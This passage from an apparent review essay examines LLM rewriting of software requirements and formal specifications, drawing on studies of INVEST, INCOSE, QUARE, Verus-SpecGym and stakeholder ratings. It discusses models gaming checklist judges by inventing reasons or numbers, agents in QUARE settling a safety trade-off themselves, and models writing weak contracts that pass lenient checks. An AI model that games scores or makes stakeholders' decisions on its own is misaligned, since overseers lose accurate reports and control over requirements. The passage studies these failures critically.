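Respondents at Austrian Post rated each rewrite on seven statements based on INVEST. These covered whether the story was easy to understand, the right size, suitably detailed and technically achievable, whether it described the task and goal, and whether its acceptance criteria were measurable and sufficient. None covered whether the rewrite kept the original meaning, so a well-written story about a different feature could have scored 5 on all seven.

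A more recent study, *LLM-Assisted INVEST Evaluation and Improvement of User Stories* by Hernández-Agüero, Quesada-López and Chaves-Sánchez, has the same gap. It used GPT-5.1 in February 2026 on 49 real stories from a Costa Rican project to build software for managing student scholarships. The model and three experienced requirements engineers scored each story from 1 to 5 on the six INVEST criteria. The model then rewrote the stories under expert supervision, and both the model and the engineers scored them again. The engineers' median score for the rewritten stories was 5 on every criterion.

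That is a smaller jump than it sounds, because the experts already liked most of the stories. In the before-and-after tests, which cover 42 of the 49 stories, the experts' median scores rose from 4 to 5 for "small" and "testable" and from 4.5 to 5 for "estimable". Neither the experts' scores nor the model's changed significantly for "valuable", the criterion closest to the stakeholder's goal, but those scores were already high and had little room to rise.

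Wake wanted a negotiable story to leave the details open, whereas the scholarship study defines "negotiable" as "sufficient detail to discuss and prioritize". A model that adds details the customer never mentioned would make a story worse by Wake's definition but could improve it by the study's.

"Testable" has a related problem. In the study, a story is testable if someone can check it with Given–When–Then criteria, which set out a starting situation, an event and the expected result, and if these criteria cover alternatives and errors as well as the normal case. The rewriting prompt required the same format, and the model later scored its own rewrites against this standard. A rewrite that followed the prompt was therefore likely to score higher, whether or not the university wanted the new criteria.

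GPT-5.1 doesn't seem to have overrated its own work. Its median scores for independence, negotiability, estimability and testability stayed at 4, and it scored more harshly than the experts did. The weakness is in what GPT-5.1 and the experts were scoring.

Hernández-Agüero and colleagues also report "semantic agreement" above 85–90% for most criteria after the rewrite. They grouped the scores into negative (1–2), neutral (3) and positive (4–5), and counted agreement when the model's score and an expert's fell into the same group, so the figure doesn't measure whether the rewrite preserved a story's meaning. A rewrite that reversed the meaning would still count as agreement if the model and the expert both gave it a 4 for testability.

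The model also proposed splitting five stories into 21 smaller ones, which raised the total from 49 to 65. Small stories are easier to plan, but splitting a story can omit a condition that links two steps. Suppose a story lets a coordinator approve a scholarship only after two staff members have reviewed the request. If a rewriter splits it into one story about reviewing and another about approving, each could score well even if neither requires the reviews to come before the approval.

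A checklist can also reward an invented purpose. In *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?*, Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues (2025) wrote detailed scoring instructions for user stories about a summer camp. One criterion was how clearly a story states its reason. A story about a parent who wants to enrol children "so that they can be admitted to camp" got top marks, although that reason adds hardly anything. A story about an administrator who wants to create rules for campers got the lowest mark because it gives no reason. A rewriter could raise the administrator's story from 1 to 3 by adding "so that everyone stays safe". If the real reason was a demand from the camp's insurer, the programmer would then have a clear but misleading explanation.

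With these instructions, the best model agreed closely with the human scores (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). So a model can apply such a checklist much as people do, including the items that a false reason would satisfy.

Model judges may also give more credit for numbers than people do. *QUARE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which five agents, each responsible for a concern such as safety or efficiency, write requirements from a project description and negotiate over conflicts. A model scored the results against ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, and two people scored a sample of 74 requirements without knowing which system had produced them. For feasibility, the model gave QUARE 4.97 and a rival system, MARE, 3.73. The people scored them almost equally, at 4.30 and 4.27. Cheng and colleagues attribute the model's larger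 gaps to its sensitivity to explicit signs of measurability, such as numeric thresholds and references to standards. A model judge might therefore score the clinic's requirement higher for including "within 15 minutes", a threshold that nobody at the clinic asked for.

The model judge also gave full marks for correctness to all three systems in the comparison. These were benchmark projects, so there was no stakeholder who could say whether the requirements were correct.

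### Taking the judge away

The test for specification gaming is to remove the score and see whether the rewrites change. Roßkothen, Fuchß and colleagues, working with the automotive software supplier Vector, came close to doing this in *On Converting Natural Language Requirements into Semi-Formal Templates Using LLMs*. They had models convert ordinary requirements into MASTeR templates, which are fixed sentence patterns. In the full version of their method, one model judge checked the template and another scored each rewrite on INCOSE's nine characteristics. The rewriting model then tried again using the judges' comments. In a simpler version, the same model rewrote the requirements without judges.

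Five requirements specialists at Vector rated the results with the original requirement in front of them. They didn't know that one of the options came from people:

| Version | Accept as it is | Small changes | Useful draft | No help | Average (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 with judges | 57 | 11 | 19 | 16 | 1.93 |
| Qwen3 without judges | 49 | 21 | 22 | 11 | 1.94 |
| People | 53 | 18 | 17 | 15 | 1.93 |

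On average, the judges made no difference to how useful the specialists found the rewrites. They may have led to more rewrites that the specialists would accept unchanged and more that they would throw away, but the numbers are too small to be sure. This isn't a clean test of gaming, because the prompt described the nine INCOSE characteristics in both versions. Still, if revising a text to meet a checklist reliably improved it, the specialists should have found the rewrites more useful with the judges.

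The human rewrites, which students and researchers had produced for an earlier study, did no better than the model's. People make errors of this sort too, so a fair estimate of the harm from a model's rewrite would compare it with what a person would have written.

Roßkothen and colleagues also anticipated one way the rewriting model could game the judge. If the judge's feedback is that a requirement needs a specific value to be unambiguous, a filter removes that feedback before it reaches the rewriting model. Otherwise the model could meet the judge's criterion only by making up a number. The requirement keeps its lower score, but leaving it vague is right when nobody has supplied the value.

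### What the human supervisors did

These researchers all recommend human oversight, but people did quite different jobs in each study. At Austrian Post, a Scrum master (who helps an agile team run its process) and a product owner reviewed the agents' plan before the agents followed it. The only reported check on the finished stories was the questionnaire. After the comments about authentication, Zhang and colleagues concluded that a product owner needs to validate the output.

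In the scholarship project, three experts, two of whom knew the scholarship system, checked the rewrites against the project's context before the second scoring and tried to keep the scope from growing. The instructions also required the model to record cases where it couldn't write a measurable criterion without adding information. These precautions were sensible, but they mean that the final scores reflect the experts' work as well as the model's. Hernández-Agüero and colleagues don't report how many rewrites the experts corrected or rejected, which would have been the study's best evidence of how often GPT-5.1 changed a story's meaning.

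The third arrangement involves people earlier. Feneberger and Plösch (2026), in *Semi-Automated Requirement Refactoring for INCOSE Guideline Compliance*, found that just telling a model to improve requirements fixes some problems but creates others, including redundant or incorrect additions. Their tool works through INCOSE's rules and asks the requirements engineer a question when it detects an ambiguity or a missing detail, whereas SpecFix would choose an interpretation itself. The fourth prediction was that rewriters settle ambiguities without flagging them. Designers can therefore prevent this, at least for ambiguities that the tool detects. An engineer who doesn't know the answer still has to ask the stakeholder.

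None of these studies reports asking the person who wrote the original requirement whether the rewrite means the same thing, a check that some studies in the next section include.

### Comparing the rewrite with the original

Feneberger and Plösch did check whether their tool changed the meaning of requirements, and found no change in 92% of its suggestions. They tested it on 75 requirements that they had labelled by hand for violations of each INCOSE rule. The average number of violated rules per requirement fell by 59%.

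This is more useful than a quality score alone because it shows both the benefit and the damage. But the 92% is a share of suggestions, and one requirement can receive several. If each suggestion independently has an 8% chance of changing the meaning, a requirement that receives three has a 22% chance of at least one change (1 − 0.92³). Comparing the original with the rewrite also can't show whether the original matched the stakeholder's goal.

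QUARE's figure for "semantic preservation" is higher, at 94.9%, but it measures something else. Cheng and colleagues calculate it with BERTScore, which rates the similarity of two texts by matching their words, using numerical representations that a language model computes from each word's context. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the BERTScore for every pair of requirements, one from an earlier set and one from a later set.
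2. Match the requirements one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, giving zero to any requirement left without a partner.
3. Divide the total by the number of requirements in the larger set.

The earlier set here is the agents' first draft, and the later set is that draft after they merged and tidied it. The calculation doesn't use the stakeholder's project description, which contained only five or ten requirements. If an agent misread the description at the start and kept the same mistake throughout, the score wouldn't drop.

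Cheng and colleagues also report 100% preservation during the negotiation. This follows from the design, because the agents record conflicts and possible resolutions at that stage and don't change the wording until later.

The score can also stay high when a requirement is lost or changed. QUARE produced 35 requirements per project on average, so deleting one and leaving the others untouched would give 34/35, or 97.1%, which is above QUARE's average score. Changing a number could lower the score even less. In an example about self-driving cars, the safety agent required the car to combine its sensor data within 500 milliseconds, while the efficiency agent required 30. Those limits differ by a factor of nearly 17, yet QUARE's conflict detector, which uses the same underlying language model as the BERTScore calculation, gave the two sentences a similarity of 0.91.

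The agents resolved that conflict with a fast path, which must finish within 30 milliseconds in at least 99% of cases, and a slower, more thorough check when the system detects an anomaly. This may well be good engineering, but it weakens the efficiency requirement, which had allowed no exceptions. The car plans ten times a second, so a 1% allowance permits a late result about every ten seconds on average. Someone responsible for the car should decide whether that is acceptable, but in QUARE the two agents decided it themselves.

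Roßkothen and colleagues compared several automatic similarity scores with their specialists' ratings, and the best single measure, a form of BERTScore, had a correlation of 0.45. That could help a team choose which rewrites to review first, but it is too weak to replace reviewing them. The same researchers cite an experiment by Okamoto and Kusumoto, who used language models to reorganise whole specifications into a standard structure. The models produced the intended structure, but 20% of the requirements that the researchers checked by hand had been lost. A reader who saw only the new document could easily have missed the loss.

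### What an 8% error rate does to a document

Specifications contain many requirements, so even an 8% error rate can mean that several of them change. Suppose a model edits each of the 50 requirements in a document once, and nobody reviews the result. If each edit independently has an 8% chance of changing the meaning, the expected number of changed requirements is 50 × 0.08 = 4. The chance that all 50 keep their meaning is 0.92⁵⁰, or about 1.5%, so the chance that at least one changes is about 98%.

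Each of these assumptions could be wrong, and some matter more than others:

| Assumption changed | Expected number of changed requirements | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 98% |
| Each requirement gets two edits | 7.7 | Over 99.9% |
| Errors affect blocks of ten requirements together | 4 | 34% |
| A reviewer catches three-quarters of the errors | 1 | 64% |

Errors might cluster if the model misunderstood a term that ten requirements shared. A document would then be more likely to have no errors, but one that had errors would have more of them, and they would probably be easier to spot.

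The last row is closest to how Feneberger and Plösch intend people to use their tool, which makes suggestions to an engineer. A reviewer who catches three out of four errors is doing well, because a changed sentence usually reads as smoothly as an unchanged one. Even with such a reviewer, about two documents in three would contain at least one requirement whose meaning had changed.

The 8% figure is uncertain because it comes from one tool and 75 requirements. Another model could easily do better or worse, and some of the changes may have been trivial or even improvements. The calculation shows only that a low error rate per edit doesn't make a whole document safe without review. A team can repeat it with its own error rate.

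### Whether higher scores lead to better software

There is little evidence that higher-quality requirements lead to better software overall, a benefit for which a company might accept a few changed meanings. In *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality*, Frattini, Fucci and colleagues (2024) refer to their earlier review of publications on requirements quality, in which only 18% had determined the effects of quality defects empirically. Many of the rest propose tools for detecting or removing defects without showing that the defects do harm.

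A controlled experiment tested the effects of passive voice and ambiguous pronouns, two faults that writing guides warn against. Twenty-five people from industry and universities read four requirements and drew domain models, which are diagrams of the things a system deals with and how they relate. Passive voice had only a minor effect on the diagrams, but ambiguous pronouns had a strong one, most notably leading people to draw incorrect relationships. One of the paper's examples describes a processing unit that stores data for scientific evaluation and then adds that "it" must comply with certain principles. A reader could take "it" to mean the unit, the data or the evaluation.

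The weak result for passive voice fits the other evidence. In an earlier experiment, 15 students worked from active or passive versions of seven requirements, and the passive versions seemed to make them leave out relationships. Frattini, Fucci and Torkar reanalysed the data in *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* and found that the effects were much less significant than the first researchers had thought. *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* (2024) concludes from three studies that passive voice makes domain models slightly less complete.

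If a checklist counts passive verbs and ambiguous pronouns as equal faults, removing a harmless passive raises the score as much as fixing a pronoun that would have misled the programmer. Passives are also easy to detect automatically, so a rewriter can raise the score with little effort by removing them.

Either repair can change the meaning. Putting a passive sentence into the active voice requires a subject, and if the author didn't name one, the rewriter has to guess. The clinic's rewriter had this problem when the manager wrote about "a cancelled appointment" without saying who cancelled it. Removing a passive also brings only a small benefit. Replacing an ambiguous pronoun is more worthwhile, but people often choose the wrong meaning. Frattini and colleagues cite an experiment by Kamsties and others in which students misinterpreted 20–37% of ambiguous pronouns while turning requirements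 into a formal specification. If a rewriter makes the same mistake in plain English, the new sentence will score better even though its meaning is wrong.

Some supposed defects are useful for certain jobs. In *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*, Hey and Frattini (2026) labelled quality defects in 189 descriptions of how people use a system, taken from a tourism project and a healthcare project. They ran five automated methods for finding the code that implements each description. Long steps, negatives and pronouns tended to make the methods less accurate. Implementation details, which most guides tell authors to leave out, tended to help slightly, probably because the same words appear in the code.

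By that measure, the clinic's text-message requirement could be better than the faithful version, because the program is likely to contain "text message" but not "before setting out". A programmer would find the right code sooner, but a patient with only a landline would still make a wasted trip. Hey and Frattini argue that something counts as a defect only if it harms some later activity, so a team has to decide which activities matter before it can define quality.

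Domain models and links to code are only intermediate steps toward software. The closest evidence on running programs comes from Jia and colleagues, who found that programs did slightly worse after language models had simply rewritten the tasks to make them clearer.

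## What stakeholders say about rewrites of their own requirements

The person who wrote a requirement can judge whether a rewrite says what they meant, which the quality checklists don't cover. When researchers have asked, people have mostly preferred the model's version. Their answers are the best evidence that rewriting can bring a text closer to its author's goal.

For *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues asked 26 software engineering students and professionals in Germany to write five user stories each for a new integrated development environment (IDE), the program programmers use to write and test code. All the participants used IDEs, so they were real stakeholders. A moderator pasted each person's stories into a prompt for GPT-4o, along with the person's age, gender, education, work experience and IDE experience. The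 prompt's instructions were to act as a product owner and make the stories clearer, more complete and easier to understand, in wording that suited the person. Participants then compared each revision with their original on a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better".

The typical rating was "better" for alignment with intent, readability, reasoning and lack of ambiguity, and nobody rated any revision "much worse". For 43% of the revisions, participants said GPT-4o had added something important that they had left out, and for 35% they said the revision helped them understand their own requirement. So the model often supplied the kind of tacit knowledge that analysts struggle to get out of customers. IDEs are a favourable case because GPT-4o had presumably read a lot about what programmers want from them. Mircea and colleagues warn that it may do worse on novel products.

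Participants rated some revisions worse than the originals, but this is hard to see in the main statistical test because it uses each person's median rating. Someone who found three revisions better and two worse counts as "better". No median fell below neutral on any question, so all four questions had almost the same effect size (about 0.88) and could not be ranked. When the researchers treated the 130 ratings separately, the effect was about 0.85 for readability, reasoning and lack of ambiguity, but 0.76 for alignment with intent. Participants also rated alignment "worse" more often than the other three. GPT-4o usually improved both the wording and the match with intent, but it improved the wording more reliably.

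The written comments show the same pattern. Participants named clearer phrasing and better readability as strengths 13 times each, but preserving the original idea only twice. On weaknesses, 17 comments reported no problems, but nine mentioned "loss of meaning, focus, or thematic deviation". One participant said a revision had missed the core of the requirement.

Participants knew that an AI had written the revisions, which may have raised or lowered their ratings. They may also have liked the more polished text and rated it higher on every question, including alignment. Participants had no chance to revise their own stories, so we don't know how much of the improvement a second attempt would have produced.

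### Who noticed the errors

Participants said that seven of the 130 revisions (5%) introduced a factual or logical error. The ten more experienced participants reported six of these among their 50 revisions, and the sixteen less experienced participants reported one among their 80. Mircea and colleagues suggest that experienced people are more sensitive to errors. If so, the less experienced group may have missed most of theirs, since at the experienced group's rate of 12%, nine or ten of their revisions would have been faulty.

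The researchers give only the counts and don't test the difference. If seven errors fell at random among the 130 revisions, the experienced group would get six or more of them only about 1.3% of the time. That calculation assumes the revisions are independent, but each person judged five. Two exacting people could have reported all six errors, and then the split would be weak evidence that experience matters.

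GPT-4o may also have made more mistakes for the experienced group. Their stories were probably more specialised, and GPT-4o was prompted to match its vocabulary and level of detail to the person, so its revisions for them may have been more technical and contained more details that could be wrong. No independent expert checked for errors that the participants had missed.

A rewrite can change the goal without any factual or logical error, so even a real difference here wouldn't show who can catch a changed goal. The clinic's text-message requirement, for example, contains no false statement or contradiction. The alignment question is more closely related to the goal, but the two groups' ratings on it did not differ significantly. With only 26 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. A proper test would plant known changes in the revisions and show both groups the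 same revisions.

Psychologists have run a test like this on people's opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements on a paper form. They then used a hidden slip of paper to reverse two of the statements, so that someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that this should be permitted. When asked to read out and explain their answers, participants left about half of the reversals uncorrected, often arguing coherently for the opposite of what they had said. In all, 69% of participants missed at least one reversal.

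People who said they held strong moral views were no better than the rest at catching reversals. Politically active people caught more reversals when the statements concerned current controversies than when they concerned abstract principles. This fits the idea that knowing the subject helps, as it may have helped the experienced IDE users.

People notice changes even less often when the text isn't theirs. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI-written answers and sometimes showed them the rejected answer as the one they had picked. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps.

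In both experiments, participants couldn't see the original and nobody had mentioned a change. The IDE users had both versions and were looking for differences, so they should have done much better. The experiments are closer to what happens when a stakeholder signs off a finished document weeks later without the first draft.

### Changes that authors approve

Some AI edits change the meaning so blatantly that an author who saw both texts would surely object. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models edit 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America wasn't ready. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits but kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, which no longer followed.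 The researchers used an existing collection of essays, so the student had no chance to object.

Changes of degree are harder to notice. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 people in Britain write paragraphs giving their views on political proposals. A model then wrote another version from the person's paragraph, their bullet points or just a score for how much they agreed with the proposal. Writers could edit the model's version until it reflected their opinion, but they left it unchanged 77% of the time. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better.

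Other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing where they came from. On 100-point scales, the model's versions made the writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. Most of the writers had said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. The distortions were smaller but still present when the model had the writer's full paragraph, as a requirements rewriter normally would.

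Two follow-up studies suggest that writers were approving of something besides accuracy, though the model may have corrected originals that undersold their views. The researchers measured the shift from how readers saw the original paragraph, so an understated original would produce the same figures. In the first study, a pop-up warning that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI text or preferred it. In the second, Röttger and colleagues generated several versions and picked the one that a trained model predicted would exaggerate least. This cut the exaggeration by about half, but writers preferred the AI text in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. The chosen versions also sounded less clear and confident, which probably explains the drop.

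These numbers come from political opinions and models from mid-2025, so they won't apply to software. But the same thing could happen with a requirement. A rewriter might turn a tentative wish into a firm duty, and the author might approve because the new sentence sounds decisive.

### Fifty project ideas

In *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering*, Hymel and Johnson (2025) avoided one weakness of the IDE study by hiding which text came from the AI. Fifty people described software they wanted built. GPT-4 turned each description into a list of features from a single prompt, and a freelance expert wrote another list in an hour without AI. Each person then rated how well the two lists matched what they had in mind. GPT-4's lists averaged 8.45 out of 10 and the experts' lists averaged 7.35. Ratings of the experts' lists also varied more.

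A bias towards AI doesn't explain this result. Participants gave an average score of 8.52 to the lists they believed a human had written and 7.38 to those they believed AI had written, whether or not they had guessed right.

There are other possible explanations. GPT-4's list was always "Document 01", so participants may have favoured the list they read first. It also had 38 features on average, against the experts' 33. A longer list is more likely to include what someone wanted, and a few features that nobody asked for may not do much to lower a single score for the whole list. Participants' ratings of completeness did not differ significantly. Crowdbotics, which employed both researchers, sponsored the study.

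A more serious limitation is that the experts couldn't talk to the customer. If they asked for more information, the researchers told them to use their best guess. Asking questions is a large part of a requirements expert's job, so the study compares GPT-4's guesses with the experts' guesses. GPT-4's were somewhat better and cost about six cents, compared with $100 for the experts'. An expert who had spent the hour interviewing the customer might have beaten both.

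### Revealing a preference or forming one

Suppose an IDE user asks for faster search, and the model adds that results should appear as the user types. The user agrees that this matters, but they may have wanted it all along and forgotten to write it down, or only started wanting it when they read it. In either case, they could honestly answer yes when Mircea and colleagues asked whether the revision introduced aspects that participants "had not explicitly stated, but considered important".

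There is good evidence that suggestions can shape what people think. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied people writing about social media with an assistant designed to favour one side. They interviewed 19 writers over replays of their sessions and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers often started judging the assistant's suggestions before they had finished thinking of their own points, then built on those suggestions. Topics from the suggestions tended to appear in the final essays, even after the researchers allowed for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control because they could always edit the result. In two experiments with 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* found that the effect extended to the opinions people gave in a survey afterwards.

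Those assistants were biased on purpose and interrupted people while they were writing. The IDE users wrote all five stories before seeing any revision, so they at least had their own ideas to compare the revisions with.

A requirements analyst could fairly reply that customers have always discovered what they want by reacting to proposals, which is the purpose of prototypes and interviews. In *How Do Requirements Evolve During Elicitation?*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Debnath (2022) measured how much human analysts contribute. Thirty people acting as analysts each interviewed a fictional customer twice about software for running summer camps. The person playing the customer had studied about 50 user stories beforehand. Only 30–38% of the stories the analysts then wrote had content fully traceable to the customer's original ideas, and 12–20% covered completely new topics. About half of the analysts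 added requirements for security or privacy. Sixteen wrote stories for the children at the camp as users, although the original idea gave them no access to the system. Ferrari and colleagues conclude that analysts and customers create requirements together.

This reply works well for the IDE study. Each participant had the original and the revision, considered whether the model had added anything and said whether it mattered, so a preference they formed this way was still their own. This comes close to the earlier test for a legitimate change, which is that someone with the authority to accept it does so knowing it is a change.

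The reply is weaker when a rewrite is presented as "improved wording" and nobody asks what it added. A choice is obvious when an interviewer asks "Should the children have accounts too?" but not when it is built into a smoothly revised sentence. The summer camp study also can't show that the analysts' additions were good, because the customer had no real camp to run.

Ralph (2013), in *The Illusion of Requirements in Software Development*, gives another reason for caution. Ralph uses "requirement" in a narrow sense, for a feature that every design must have if it is to achieve the goal. If n designs would work, and their features form the sets F₁ to Fₙ, the requirements are the features common to all of them:

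R = F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ Fₙ

If the clinic could prevent wasted trips by either texting or phoning patients in time, the text message isn't a requirement in this sense, because only one of the designs includes it. When the designs have nothing in common, R is empty and there is only a goal. Ralph argues, from research on anchoring and fixation, that people explore fewer alternatives once someone has labelled an incidental feature a requirement. The manager who approves the text-message version might therefore never think of phoning patients, and might later say sincerely that the clinic wanted text messages.

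Wu cites experiments in which swapping people's choices in this way affected what they chose later, and even how they intended to vote. If approving a rewrite has a similar effect, asking the stakeholder afterwards is a weaker check than it seems, because their idea of what they wanted may have changed to match the rewrite.

An experiment could distinguish managers who remember what they meant from those who adopt the meaning of a rewrite. Researchers could take managers who had written the same requirement and randomly show half of them a revision that calls for a text and no phone call, and the other half one that calls for a phone call and no text. Suppose 80% of each group said that their version was what they had meant all along. Because the groups were random, if all those answers were accurate, about 80% of all the managers would have meant texts only and about 80% phone calls only.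 Nobody can have meant both, so at least 30% of the managers must have taken the intention from the revision they were shown.

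## Formal specifications that pass every check and say less than was asked

People may remember a requirement differently after reading a rewrite of it, which makes them unreliable judges of whether its meaning changed. A formal specification is easier to judge because it is written in a mathematical notation with one fixed meaning. Researchers can run it on examples or prove theorems about it to find out what behaviour it permits. Language models now translate English requirements into such specifications, and these translations give the most exact evidence on how a rewrite changes what a text requires. This evidence is limited because most of the tasks are short programming exercises with unusually precise English.

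### What a program verifier proves

A formal specification for a piece of code usually has two parts, which together form its contract. The precondition describes the inputs the code has to handle, and the postcondition describes what must be true of the output. For a program that looks up a name in a phone list, the precondition might be that the list is in alphabetical order, and the postcondition might be that the program returns the name's position, or −1 if the name isn't there.

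A program verifier is a tool that tries to prove that a program p meets its contract:

for every input x, if Pre(x) then Post(x, p(x))

A proof gives a stronger guarantee than testing. Lahiri (2026) explains in *Intent Formalization* that tests cover finitely many inputs and runtime checks catch a violation only when it happens, while a proof covers every input. But the proof applies only to the formula, which does not contain the English requirement.

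*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with sorting. Suppose the requirement is to sort a list, but the postcondition says only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this postcondition, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The verifier will prove the program correct for every input.

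Closing the gap takes more than one extra condition. For example, the input 3, 1, 3 should give 1, 3, 3. Each row below adds a condition to the ones above it.

| Condition on the output | A wrong output that the contract still permits |
|---|---|
| No item is smaller than the one before it | The empty list |
| It has as many items as the input | 1, 2, 3 |
| Every item comes from the input | 3, 3, 3 |
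| Every value in the input appears | 1, 1, 3 |
| Each value appears as often as in the input | None |

A contract that stopped at the fourth row would look thorough and still permit a program that loses data.

Experts miss such gaps too. Lahiri describes a contract that GPT-4 wrote for finding the items two lists have in common. It required every item in the result to occur in both lists and allowed no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list satisfies it because the contract doesn't require the result to include the common items. The fix was to change one "if" to "if and only if".

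Adding a precondition has the opposite effect. It weakens the contract as a whole because the program no longer has to handle some inputs. If the precondition contradicts itself, no input satisfies it and every program passes. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in the output of Houdini, an older tool that proposes conditions from templates and drops those the verifier refutes. In 91% of Houdini's verified contracts that had a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input.

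A verifier is therefore much better at exposing contracts that are too strong than contracts that are too weak. A contract that is too strong makes a correct program fail to verify, so somebody has to find out why, while one that is too weak causes no failure. The railway crossing proof had the opposite pattern because it ran from the specification to the requirement. A project needs both arguments, and a program verifier supplies only the one from the program to the specification.

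### Contest problems as a test of translation

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can write faithful contracts, meaning preconditions and postconditions, for Verus, a Rust verifier. The agents wrote contracts for 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The researchers checked these against the site's official tests and against inputs that competitors had submitted to break each other's solutions. A contract passed only if it accepted every valid input and correct output in the tests and rejected every invalid input and wrong output.

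Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models passed on between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their contracts didn't compile. The leading companies have since released stronger models, so the kinds of error are more informative than the pass rates.

In one problem, the program must split a range of whole numbers into pairs that each have a greatest common divisor of 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition requiring only that the two numbers in a pair are not both even. Every correct answer meets this condition, because two even numbers share the factor 2, but some wrong answers meet it too. For the range 3 to 6, the contract accepts the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6), which Codeforces rejects because 3 and 6 share the factor 3. The translation therefore only weakens the original requirement.

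In another problem, the goal is to choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a formula for comparing two rectangles by this ratio but never used it, so its contract accepts any rectangle the sticks can form. A reviewer skimming the text would see the formula and could easily assume that the contract used it.

Most of these errors don't look like misreadings of the problem. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could solve, in Python, 153 (82%) of the 187 problems for which it had written an unfaithful contract. So it usually understood the problem well enough to program a solution, but lost part of it when writing the contract. The errors also varied between attempts. Over three runs, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a passing contract at least once for 76% of the problems, but all three times for only 35%.

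The feedback the agents received may have encouraged weak contracts. While working, they could check a draft against three sample cases, all valid inputs or correct outputs, so a contract that accepted everything would have passed. The final scoring also included invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Without them, GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate would have risen from 58% to 77%. Nearly a fifth of its contracts therefore accepted all the correct data but also some incorrect data. The difference was smaller for Opus 4.6 (51% to 59%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (78% to 82%).

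Some contracts were too strong instead. One problem asks how many points with whole-number coordinates lie inside a set of circles. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the postcondition as a long calculation that cut the circles into intervals, sorted them, merged the overlaps and added up the lengths. The calculation contains a mistake, so the contract rejects the correct answer of 13 for two small circles. Opus 4.6 found a simpler formula and got it right. A correct program would fail to verify against Gemini's contract, and a developer who trusted the contract might break the program to make it pass.

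Leaving a condition out of a precondition can also make a contract too strong. In one problem, the program is given a set of rectangles and must find a point that lies in all of them or all but one. The problem statement guarantees that such a point exists, but GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both left this guarantee out of their preconditions. Their preconditions therefore allow three rectangles that are far apart, where no point lies in two of them. The guarantee is a domain assumption in Zave and Jackson's sense, and the program can't be proved correct without it.

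### When the model also sees faulty code

Models often write specifications for software that already exists and may contain bugs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, reproduced this situation with 903 faulty C programs that people submitted to programming contests. They gave each model the English requirement and the faulty program, without mentioning the fault, and asked for a formal specification.

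When a program doesn't do what the requirement asks, a faithful specification should make verification fail. If the program passes, the specification is either weak, meaning it leaves out the condition that the program violates, or misled, meaning it describes what the faulty program does. Suppose a clinic wants reminders sent 24 hours before an appointment and the program sends them 12 hours before. A weak specification would require only a reminder at some point. A misled one would require it 12 hours before, which forbids what the clinic wanted.

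| Specifications for the 903 faulty programs | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, program fails | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Misled, program passes | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Weak, program passes | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Unfaithful, but program fails anyway | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Not classifiable | 82 | 303 | 116 |

The remaining specifications had syntax errors. Each model produced a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs. Of the specifications that let a faulty program pass, 111 were misled and 74 were weak. Misled specifications outnumbered weak ones for every model, though only slightly for DeepSeek.

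The automatic labels need some care because they depend on running the faulty program with the specification compiled into runtime checks. A specification that copied the fault exactly should raise no more alarms there than a weak one. The hand labels are better evidence, and they show the same imbalance. Analysts examined 150 of the specifications and judged 48 to be misled and 27 weak. Wang and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which probably lowered the number of faithful specifications.

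Demanding more precision would help with a vague specification, but it wouldn't correct a misled one, which is already precise. In the terms used for rewrites, a misled specification is a shift, because it permits wrong behaviour and excludes right behaviour, and the shift is towards whatever else the model was reading. This complicates the first prediction, which implies that a rewriter should lose fewer qualifiers when it has more context. Reasons and sources are helpful context, but the current state of the software may not be, because a rewriter that sees the code while tidying a requirement could write an existing bug into it.

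The largest group of unfaithful specifications, with 368 cases, fits neither description. The programs in these cases failed to verify, so the specifications didn't certify a bug. They could be too strong, inconsistent or about something else, and the study doesn't break them down by direction. The results therefore don't show that most errors come from copying the code.

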